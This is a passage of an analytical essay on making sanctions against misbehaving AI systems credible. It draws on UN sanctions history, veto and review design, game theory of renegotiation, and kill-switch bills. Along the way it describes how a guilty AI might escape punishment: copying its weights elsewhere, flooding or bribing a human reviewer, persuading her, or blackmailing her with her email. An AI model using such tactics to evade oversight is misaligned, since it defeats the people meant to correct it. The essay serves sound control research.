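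The expiry date then raised the chance of punishment. A government that holds back early on can still punish later, but if it holds back just before the date, it loses the threat for good. A system that is already misbehaving and hopes to last until the sunset should therefore expect humans to be most willing to punish it in the final weeks. The date can also push humans to punish when they would rather have kept the threat in reserve. *The risks of the draw* (2025), from the European think tank ECFR, calls it a "bitter irony" that Europe ended a deal it had spent a decade trying to preserve.

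The sunset also gave Iran a new argument, that Resolution 2231 and everything under it ended on 18 October 2025, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026). But the resolution cancels its own expiry if a state has used the snapback. Russia and China hold that the three governments had no right to use it. According to the UN, the American representative complained in March 2026 that Russia and China were blocking the sanctions committee's work.

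In September 2026 eleven Council members voted to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor compliance, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, as Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reported. The monitoring lapsed, while the sanctions, which needed no renewal, stayed in place. By then the IAEA could no longer fully monitor Iran's programme, as The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) noted. Humans who make a punishment permanent but renew the monitor's funding every year could likewise end up with a punishment still in force and no monitor.

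A snapback for AI systems would need a much shorter notice period. Thirty days gives a government time to negotiate, but it would give an AI system plenty of time to copy its weights elsewhere. Humans could suspend the system when they give notice and let the suspension become final unless they agree to lift it.

### Sanctions on Iraq with no end date

The restored sanctions on Iran have no end date, and lifting them takes a resolution that any permanent member can veto. The same was true of the sanctions on Iraq throughout the 1990s. The Council imposed them in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and in April 1991 tied much of the relief to Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It reviewed the sanctions regularly, but could change them only by agreeing to act, which the United States could block alone.

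The UN sanctions on Iraq continued by default, which made them very hard to escape. By the late 1990s France and Russia wanted to ease them and couldn't. If the sanctions had run for a year at a time, as some of the Security Council's 2001 sanctions on Liberia did, either country could have ended them by vetoing their renewal. A target of expiring sanctions can therefore concentrate on winning over one permanent member, which may be easier than complying.

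But the same default weakened the assurance. In 1997 the American Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, publicly disagreed that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Iraq's leaders had little reason to comply after that, and they stopped cooperating with inspectors the following year. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991, so the sanctions had been punishing it partly for weapons it no longer had. Most of the sanctions ended only in 2003, after the United States and its allies had overthrown the government.

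In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron proposed a way for the Council to stop a single permanent member from keeping a measure in force. Galbraith describes the proposal as akin to a trigger termination.

Suppose again that humans want a suspended AI system to reveal its hidden copies, which are worth 6 to it, and offer to end its suspension three months early, which is worth 10 to it. If all five council members have to approve its release, the offer is worth only 0.33 × 10 = 3.3, so the system says nothing. If release follows automatically once an auditor confirms that the list of copies is complete, the system gains by talking as long as it is more than 60% sure that the auditor will confirm an honest answer. A fixed end date alone wouldn't get an answer, because the system would go free on that date either way.

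## Human vetoes and review

A human veto lets one person or body stop a punishment after the trigger has fired, on whatever grounds seem good at the time. A sunset provision, by contrast, ends a commitment on a set date whether or not that makes sense by then. The veto holder can spare a harmless system that no escape clause covers, but can also spare a guilty one.

### Approving, stopping and lifting

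What a veto does to the threat depends on when the veto-holder comes in, and on what happens if she does nothing:

- She may have to approve the punishment. When the monitor fires, nothing happens until she agrees, so her silence means release.
- She may be able to stop the punishment. It follows after a fixed delay unless she intervenes, so her silence means punishment.
- She may be able to lift the punishment. Software imposes it at once, and it runs its full length unless she ends it early.

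Suppose the reviewer gets to 60% of cases in time and decides 90% of those correctly, whether the system is guilty or harmless. If the punishment needs her approval, a guilty system that the monitor has caught has a 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% chance of being punished, so v1, the probability that a deserved punishment is cancelled, is 46%. If the punishment goes ahead unless she stops it, she spares a guilty system only when she reviews its case in time and decides wrongly, so v1 is 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. If she lifts a one-year suspension after three months, she cancels only three quarters of the loss, which is how the table counts it.

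| Veto-holder's power | Deserved punishment cancelled (v1) | Undeserved punishment cancelled (v0) | Largest gain deterred | Cost of false alarms per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 32 | 2.5 |
| Must approve | 46% | 94% | 19.2 | 0.15 |
| Can stop | 6% | 54% | 32 | 1.15 |
| Can lift after three months | 4.5% | 40.5% | 32 | 1.5 |

Letting a human reviewer stop a punishment more than halves the harm from false alarms without weakening the threat. Requiring her approval nearly eliminates that harm but makes the threat much weaker, entirely because she doesn't get to 40% of cases in time. If she got to every case in time, the two rules would have the same effect.

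A guilty system may be able to make the reviewer miss more cases. If punishment requires her approval, the system can flood her with other alerts or delay the message that asks for her decision. If this cuts the share of cases she gets to from 60% to 20%, the threat deters only misconduct worth up to 6.4, so the system would gain on balance from misconduct worth 10. Distracting her doesn't help the system if punishment goes ahead unless she vetoes it.

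People can veto a punishment only if it is delayed, and that delay is as risky as the snapback's notice period would be. Lifting a punishment later requires no delay but cannot reverse a deletion, so it seems sensible to let software suspend a system immediately but require a person's approval to delete it.

All of this assumes that the veto-holder thinks for herself. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) recounts how a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear strike in September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a computer error and didn't report a strike to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer may trust the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A veto-holder who always agrees with the monitor has a v0 of zero, so the veto has no effect.

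### Does removing the human make a threat more believable?

The Soviet Union nearly took humans out of nuclear retaliation entirely. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its Dead Hand system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the country's leaders. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to a junior official in a bunker, who still had to approve the launch.

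Schwartz and Horowitz ran three preregistered survey experiments in Britain to test whether a threat is more believable when a machine makes the final decision. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. In the other versions, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO uses them. Either Putin keeps control of the launch, or an AI system launches automatically when Russian sensors detect an attack.

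Respondents then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether they would support defying it. The table compares the automated threat with the one that Putin controlled:

| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | 20% strongly opposed defiance, compared with 10.9% |
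| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | 0.56 points higher, not significant | About 9 points fewer supported defiance |

If an AI system estimated p as the public did in the 2023 experiment, automation would raise the largest gain deterred by about 0.12 × 40, or 5. However, those respondents also thought automation made Russia over 13 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO complied. Automation raised the perceived risks of defying and complying by about the same amount, so a target that compared the two, as the system in the running example does, would have had no more reason to comply than before.

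The politicians didn't find the automated threat significantly more believable, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to justify to voters. An AI system has no voters, and if it acts on its best estimate of p, being less sure of that estimate makes no difference. An argument for automatic punishment of AI depends mainly on automation making threats more credible, and Schwartz and Horowitz found almost no such increase among politicians.

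The politicians thought nuclear use was 3.6 points more likely after an explicit threat that Putin controlled than after the vague warning, and 4.5 points more likely after an explicit automated threat. So most of the increase came from stating the punishment clearly, which humans can do without giving up a veto.

The main limit of this evidence is that it comes from humans answering questions about an imaginary crisis. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automatic system was switched on, whereas an AI system would have to find that out for itself. In the 2023 experiment, they read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later experiments because a real system might well have an override.

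### The veto-holder as a target

A guilty system saves up to 40 if its suspension is cancelled, so it may put a lot of effort into influencing the person who can cancel it.

It could try to persuade her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and others, covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

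The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

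On average, the AI shifted opinions by about 14 points in the first two experiments. Suppose it could raise a veto-holder's estimate that a system is harmless by as much. An initial estimate of 40% would become 54%. With a release price of 15, which sets the threshold at 50%, she would release the system.

That comparison probably overstates the AI's influence. The experiments used survey participants, most of whom had no particular reason to be suspicious. A veto-holder would know that the system had a lot to gain from her decision, and she would be judging facts rather than policies. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later.

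The system only has to keep the reviewer persuaded until she signs. If she can lift a suspension at any time, the system can also keep trying. With a 5% chance of success each month, it has a 46% chance of persuading her at some point during a year's suspension, although the later it succeeds, the less of the suspension it avoids. Humans can limit the number of attempts by letting her decide only on fixed dates. They could also make a release provisional until she confirms it several months later, when she is likely to have forgotten most of what impressed her.

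The system could also bribe her. If she expects to lose 6 by wrongly releasing a system, perhaps because she might lose her job, she and the system both gain from any bribe between 6 and 40. The system could offer her money it controls, valuable information, or work. Unlike an open bargain between the offender and the humans it harmed, a bribe benefits no human except the person who holds the veto.

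The reviewer may be more likely to face pressure than bribery, because the system may not have to do anything for pressure to arise. The system's customers will ask for their service back, and her employer may too. A system that had read her email could also threaten to publish something embarrassing.

### Protecting the decision

Humans can reduce the pressure by giving the veto to somebody who doesn't bear c, the cost of carrying out the punishment. A judge, for example, loses no customers when a developer suspends a system. But if she also loses nothing by punishing a harmless system, she has no reason to study the case, and a very small bribe will sway her. She needs to lose something both when she punishes a harmless system and when she spares a harmful one, for example because another court reviews her decisions.

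How much a judge should lose for each mistake depends on how common misconduct is. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 99 harmless systems for every 9 guilty ones. Without further evidence, a judge who wanted to minimise her losses would release every flagged system, unless she would lose more than 11 times as much for freeing a guilty one as for punishing a harmless one.

Humans can also require several people to agree before they release a system. Suppose a guilty system has a 50% chance of persuading each person, and a harmless system has a 90% chance. With a single veto-holder, the threat deters misconduct worth up to 17.6. If three people must all agree, a guilty system succeeds only 12.5% of the time and the threat deters misconduct worth up to 30.4, but only 73% of harmless systems are released. A majority vote among three adds little deterrence, because a guilty system with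 a 50% chance of persuading each person also has a 50% chance of winning at least two votes.

The default matters here, as it does with the five-member council. If all three people had to approve each punishment instead, a guilty system would need to persuade only one of them. The calculation also assumes that they decide independently. If they discuss the case or rely on the same misleading report, three people may be no harder to fool than one.

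A third option is to show the veto-holder only evidence that someone else has verified. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive a conversation was. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think they had been lied to.

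When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than the debaters, who by then had trained against it. Those debaters still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points, so an AI under a word limit would still be as persuasive as a very good lawyer. An auditor who checked each claim would remove the false ones, but the system could still choose which true ones to present. Strict rules of evidence also hurt a harmless system whose best defence nobody can verify.

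### Passing the decision to a third party

If a veto-holder inside the company is too easy to sway, the developer can hand the whole decision to an outsider under a contract that requires the outsider to punish. But the parties to a contract can usually change it, as with the bond that an outside firm would agree to cancel for a small payment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, note that courts don't usually interfere when both parties agree to replace their contract with a new one.

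Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, point out that the target ignores any such contract from the start unless something prevents the two parties from changing it after the offence.

Private information can prevent the parties to a contract from renegotiating it. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. If the firm and its workers had the same information, the contract didn't deter the competitor, because they would rewrite it as soon as the competitor arrived. The contract could deter the competitor when one side had private information.

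In Gerratana and Koçkesen's model, the third party can't see what the target did. In the running example, the contract could be an insurance policy under which an insurer, for a fee, agrees to pay the developer 6 whenever the developer suspends the system. Suspending a guilty system costs the developer 5, so the payment leaves it 1 ahead. Suspending a harmless system costs it 25, which is more than the payment, so it doesn't suspend one. An AI system that knows about the policy should expect the developer to suspend it if it misbehaves and leave it alone if it doesn't.

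After an offence, the developer could offer not to suspend the system if the insurer paid it 3. The developer would then gain 3 instead of 1, and the insurer would pay 3 instead of 6. But if the insurer can't tell whether there was an offence, the developer could make the same offer when the system had behaved perfectly and nobody intended to suspend it. Since the insurer expects the threat of suspension to prevent offences, it assumes the developer is bluffing and refuses. The developer then does better to suspend the system.

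The insurer has to remain ignorant. Publishing the details of each offence helps to deter other systems, but it also gives the insurer the proof it needs to make the side deal. Even an ignorant insurer doesn't always make the contract effective. In one of Gerratana and Koçkesen's two examples, the third party is ignorant and the target still gets the outcome it would have got without a contract.

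The AI system may not be able to see the contract either. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) concludes that a contract can't make its parties' commitments believable to outsiders who can't read it if everybody knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of motivating the agent, and the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Otherwise, Katz found, terms that exist only to motivate the agent or share risk may also make a threat believable. For example, if an enforcement agency promotes inspectors who pursue violations, an AI system can expect them to pursue its own violation even if it hasn't seen any instructions to do so.

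A public announcement doesn't rule out a secret change either. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, studied contracts that the parties announce and can then renegotiate in secret. They found that whether such announcements bind depends on how the players' actions affect one another.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A statute avoids some of these problems, because an official can't privately rewrite it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill called the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to be able to shut their systems down and would fine them up to 20 million dollars a day for ignoring an order to do so. The bill isn't meant to punish AI systems, but a shutdown for any reason would still be a loss for a system that has the goal of staying on, so it matters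 who could order a shutdown and who could stop one.

The bill covers systems that took over $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act after a "covered incident", which includes a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. It also includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Incidents during structured tests don't count.

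The Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order any action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to carry out the order and preserve the model's weights and its records. Preserving these would make even a full shutdown reversible and protect the evidence.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a graduated framework that matches the government's response to the severity of the incident. The responses listed in the bill are slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving its work to a backup or an earlier version. But the Secretary would only have to consider such a framework when writing the rules, not adopt it, and the bill doesn't assign specific responses to specific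 kinds of incidents.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill has no other procedure for lifting it. A company that took three months to repair its system would have missed both deadlines and would depend on the Secretary's goodwill.

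If the Secretary did nothing, a system would stay on before an order and stay off after one. This is backwards for deterrence, because a misbehaving system might escape shutdown if nobody acts, while one that has stopped misbehaving has no assurance of being turned back on. The bill makes more sense as an emergency power, because an official should have to justify turning off a system that thousands of businesses use, and turning it back on too early could be disastrous.

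The Secretary doesn't bear the developer's losses, so in that respect she is better suited than the company to hold a veto. But she would answer to a president, and the bill requires her to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when she writes the rules. Hospitals or power companies that relied on a system would be powerful opponents of punishing it.

### Other shutdown bills

ITPro describes several rivals to Lieu and Moran's bill. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and others introduced on 15 September 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents. Such standards might help humans find and stop an agent, but they don't settle who decides to stop it. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. On 16 September, the Senate had blocked an attempt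 to fast-track a separate bill of the same name.

None of these bills seems to have become law by the middle of November. On 12 November, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, still described mandatory kill switches as proposals, only some of which would let officials order a shutdown. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers have left it unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill does name the official and defines the incidents, though quite broadly.

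Feldgoise and colleagues point out that someone other than the developer may control a shutdown switch. A shutdown might involve disconnecting a chip, a network address or a whole data centre, and the official ordering it must work out where the incident started, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call. Each company that has to act on the order can delay it by doing nothing, which in practice gives it a kind of veto. Many organisations may be unable to act at all. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down a running AI agent in real time.

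## Punishments that neither side would want to renegotiate

A veto-holder can call off a punishment on her own, whereas renegotiation requires the punisher and the offender to agree, after the offence, to replace the punishment with something they both prefer. In the running example, a year's suspension makes the humans worse off by 5 and the system by 40, so both would gain even from a plain pardon. Such a deal is hard to forbid because neither party has any reason to complain about it.

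Humans could instead choose a punishment that they would not want to give up. In the 1980s, economists used repeated two-player games to work out when such punishments exist.

### A threat that both sides would rather cancel

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, the humans and the system each cooperate or defect. For the system, cooperating means keeping to its terms, and defecting means taking what it can. For the humans, cooperating means giving the system the resources and freedom they promised it, and defecting means withholding them while still using its work. The table gives the humans' payoff first:

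| | System cooperates | System defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Humans defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If they play only once, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If they play indefinitely, they can threaten each other. Suppose the plan is to cooperate until somebody defects, and then to defect forever. A system that cooperates gets 2 in every period, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A system that defects gets 3 now and 0 afterwards. It therefore cooperates if

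2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3

which means that δ has to be at least 1/3.

This plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by abandoning it alone, even after a defection. A player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect too. But both sides would gain by agreeing to cooperate again, since at δ = 0.9 future cooperation is worth 20 to each of them and permanent mutual defection is worth 0. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue that somebody would then suggest overlooking the offence, and that players who believe cooperation works would be unlikely to give it up because one of them once cheated. A system that expects to be forgiven therefore gains 1 by defecting and loses nothing later.

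Players can end up worse off because they are able to renegotiate. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, lecture notes by the economist Debraj Ray (2006), gives an example with two rounds and three possible moves. If both players choose A they get 4 each, though either could get 5 by switching to B. If both choose B they get 3 each, and if both choose C they get 1 each. Neither player would gain by switching alone from B or C. The players agree to choose A in the first round, then B if both kept their word and C if not. Cheating gains a player 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so reasonably patient players keep their word. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will agree on B whatever happened in the first. Neither can then be trusted to choose A, so they get 3 each in the first round instead of 4.

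### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

A plan for a repeated game specifies what the players do after every possible history, so it contains a continuation for each one. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it contains no two continuations such that both players would prefer one to the other. A plan that threatens permanent defection fails this test because "cooperate forever" and "defect forever" are both continuations of it, and both players prefer the first. Bernheim and Ray independently published the same definition in 1989 under the name "internal consistency".

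The test is weak because a plan to defect in every period, whatever has happened, passes it. That plan has only one continuation, so there is nothing to compare it with. A plan is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and none of its continuations is worse for both players than a continuation of some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan. Always defecting fails this second test when the players are patient, because both would do better under a weakly renegotiation-proof plan that sustains cooperation.

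Sometimes no plan passes the strong test, as Farrell and Maskin show for two patient firms that sell the same product and compete on price. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that in almost every two-player game, sufficiently patient players have a plan that passes the weak test and is efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The punishments within that plan may still be inefficient.

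### A penance that the punisher doesn't want to forgive

A penance can replace permanent defection as the punishment. If the system defects, it has to cooperate in the next period while the humans defect, and after that both sides cooperate again. If it refuses, the penance starts over. The same rule applies to the humans if they offend.

A system that defects gains 1 now, because it gets 3 instead of 2. In the next period it gets −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3. It therefore cooperates if

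3δ ≥ 1

so δ has to be at least 1/3, just as with permanent defection.

The system also has to be willing to do the penance. If it refuses, it gets 0 instead of −1, again a gain of 1. But it then has to do the penance a period later, when it would otherwise have been back to 2, again a loss of 3. So the system accepts its punishment under the same condition, δ ≥ 1/3.

The humans get 3 during the penance and would get only 2 if they forgave the system. At δ = 0.9, the future is worth 21 to the humans and 17 to the system if the humans insist on the penance, and 20 to each if they forgive. Only the system would want to renegotiate, so the punishment stands without any device to enforce it. Farrell and Maskin show that this kind of punishment also passes the strong test if the players are patient enough.

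In 1983 Farrell conjectured that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, renegotiation would destroy every equilibrium except permanent mutual defection. Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) refuted this by showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone, using punishments that benefit the punisher. In a reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin accepted the refutation and noted that cooperation in this game survives for exactly the same discount factors with renegotiation as without it.

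Such punishments are unusually easy to find in the prisoner's dilemma. Farrell and Maskin's general condition requires a pair of actions for punishing each player. While the players take those actions, the offender must get less than it gets from cooperation, even if it cheats on the punishment, and the punisher must get at least as much as it gets from cooperation. In many games, some outcomes have no such actions. For the two firms that compete on price, a deal to share the monopoly profit is weakly renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets at least nearly a third. If a firm's share is smaller, its rival can't hold the firm's profit below that share and still earn what the deal promised the rival.

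*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) gives a counterexample to one step of the original proof and repairs the proof with slightly more demanding conditions. The penance in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on the repair, since the arithmetic above confirms it directly.

Suspension fails the second half of the general condition. Humans who suspend a useful system get less than they would by carrying on as before, so they are in the same position as the players who threatened permanent defection.

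### When the offender can pay

The penance survives renegotiation only if the system has nothing else to offer the humans. During the penance the two sides get a total of 3 − 1 = 2, but they would get 4 if they cooperated. So if the system can compensate the humans in another way, the two sides can skip the penance, cooperate, and divide the extra 2.

Suppose they divide it equally. The system then pays a fine of 2 and both cooperate, which leaves the humans with 4 and the system with 0. Both prefer this to the penance. But a system that expects the deal loses only 2 after defecting instead of 3, so it cooperates only if 2δ ≥ 1. The patience needed for deterrence has gone up from 1/3 to 1/2. The result depends heavily on who bargains better:

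| Share of the saving that the offender keeps | Fine it pays | δ needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1 | Never deterred |

This is a simple case of the theory in Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (2013). In their model the players bargain at the start of each period. If they agree, they pay each other and share the gain from agreeing. If they don't, nobody pays, and they follow a fallback for that period, which may well be bad for both. Miller and Watson assume that the fallback doesn't depend on how the talks broke down, and they find that good behaviour under agreement generally requires wasteful behaviour under disagreement. An earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, compares this to strikes and lockouts, in which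 both sides lose money until they settle.

On this view, humans need a fallback that they would carry out for as long as talks with the system are failing, and a fair share of the gains when talks succeed. They don't need a punishment that they would always carry out. But they might not get a fair share. The AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues persuaded people more effectively than elite debaters did, and a system that bargained as well as that AI persuaded might keep most of the gains. Humans could fix the fine in advance, but then they would need a reason to stick to it.

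Fines can also help. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) proves that if players are patient enough and have enough wealth to transfer, a strongly renegotiation-proof plan always exists, even in games such as price competition where none exists without payments. But a fine has to be backed by something worse if the system doesn't pay. If the humans went on cooperating and only demanded money, the system could defect, refuse to pay and collect 3 in every period. The system also needs something to pay with, which today would probably be computing time or work that its operator wouldn't otherwise get.

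### Making it costly to suggest a pardon

The definitions above assume that both sides will agree on a pardon whenever both prefer one. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov and Strulovici (2014) instead consider a game in which one player has to propose the pardon and the other can refuse it. If refusing benefits the player who refuses and leaves the proposer worse off than before, nobody will propose a pardon, and even a punishment that hurts both sides can last.

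Suppose that after an offence both sides are due to defect for five periods and then cooperate. At δ = 0.9 this is worth 11.8 to each side, and a pardon would be worth 20 to each. Now add a rule that any side that proposes a pardon and is refused must do four periods of penance. If the system asks for a pardon, the humans get 23.4 by refusing and 20 by accepting, so they refuse. The system then gets 9.7, less than the 11.8 it would have had by not asking.

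Safronov and Strulovici compare this rule to the treatment of bribery, where an official who rejects and exposes a bribe may be rewarded while the briber is punished. Developers could copy that by rewarding employees who report that a system has offered them a deal. The other half of the rule is much less plausible. If the humans proposed the pardon, the system would have to gain by refusing it, and the humans would then have to cooperate for four periods while it defected. A company with impatient customers would probably not go through with that. This method therefore protects the punishment only against offers that the system makes, although the pressure to end it early will often come from the humans.

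Farrell and Maskin describe an older argument by Geir Asheim that relies on distrust. Suppose either player can insist at any time on returning to the original rules, and those rules don't punish a defection that both players commit at once. A player who agrees to a pardon can then cheat, demand the old rules back, and escape punishment because neither player was doing what the rules required. The other player expects this and so won't agree to the pardon. Humans may have a similar reason not to pardon an AI system that has just deceived them, if they expect it to use the pardon to deceive them again.

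### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Both sides would still want to end a suspension early after it has started. If the losses build up evenly over the year, the humans lose about 0.4 and the system about 3.3 with each further month.

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline, and the episode shows how strong the pressure to restore a service can be. The government acted against the company over the risk that people would misuse the models. It wasn't punishing an AI system for misconduct, so the case is no evidence about whether sanctions deter AI systems.

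Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, on 9 June. It reserved Mythos 5 itself for vetted users such as government cyber defenders. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users, so it disabled both models for everyone.

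According to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), customers' sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors, and requests from other companies' software failed. New sessions went to models the order didn't cover, such as the older Opus 4.8. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, said the shutdown had affected customers in both countries, and he raised the question of technological sovereignty.

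Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company obeyed the order but called it disproportionate.

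The government gave way in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Both sides had reasons to settle. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, which open hostility with the administration could have obstructed. In return for access, the company agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department approved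 Fable 5 partly to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". A long shutdown of a leading American model would have worked against that aim.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to pressure and how much to the problem being solved. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that blocks the technique the government was worried about. But Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026) reported continuing warnings from experts that models like Mythos could greatly speed up sophisticated cyberattacks in the wrong hands, with banks and their decades-old systems among the most exposed. Lutnick's letter also reserved the department's right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The outcome therefore looked much like the fines in the table above, since the government gave up a restriction that hurt both sides in exchange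 for promises it valued more, and could still reimpose it.

An AI system that expected humans to settle after 18 days instead of a year would expect to lose about 2 instead of 40. In June, customers could fall back on other Anthropic models. A developer with no replacement would face more pressure to settle, and to do so sooner.

### Sanctions that humans would want to keep

The nearest thing to a penance for an AI system is probably extra work under tighter oversight. The developer takes away some of the system's freedom and computing budget and assigns it tasks that benefit the people it harmed. Suppose this lowers the system's payoff by 15 and raises the humans' by 4, net of the expense of oversight. The humans then have no reason to waive the sanction, so the system should expect it whenever the monitor flags misconduct. With the usual rates of detection and false alarm, the threat deters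 misconduct that would gain the system up to 0.8 × 15 = 12. A suspension served in full would be a larger sanction, but if the humans end it after 18 days, it deters only misconduct that would gain the system up to about 1.6.

The system may still offer something else to avoid the extra work. Suppose it can give the humans a list of security flaws it has found, which is worth 5 to them and a loss of only 6 to the system. Both sides prefer that to the extra work, so the threat deters only misconduct worth up to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 to the system. When humans choose a sanction, they therefore need to consider what else the system could give them at little loss to itself, and perhaps require it to hand that over anyway.

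It would also be enough for the sanction to leave the humans no worse off. Ray describes a lender who can make a defaulting borrower invest in a worse project. The lender earns the same interest either way, so she has no reason to relent, and she can safely lend more than she otherwise could. With illustrative numbers, she might lend 10 in the last round, 12 in the round before and 14.4 in the one before that, because the borrower has more to lose in each earlier round. But the worse project can absorb only a limited amount. If the limit is 15, she can lend 17.3 one round earlier still, and she would then earn less interest if she carried out the threat. Both she and the borrower would prefer to drop it, so in the round before that she can lend only 10 again.

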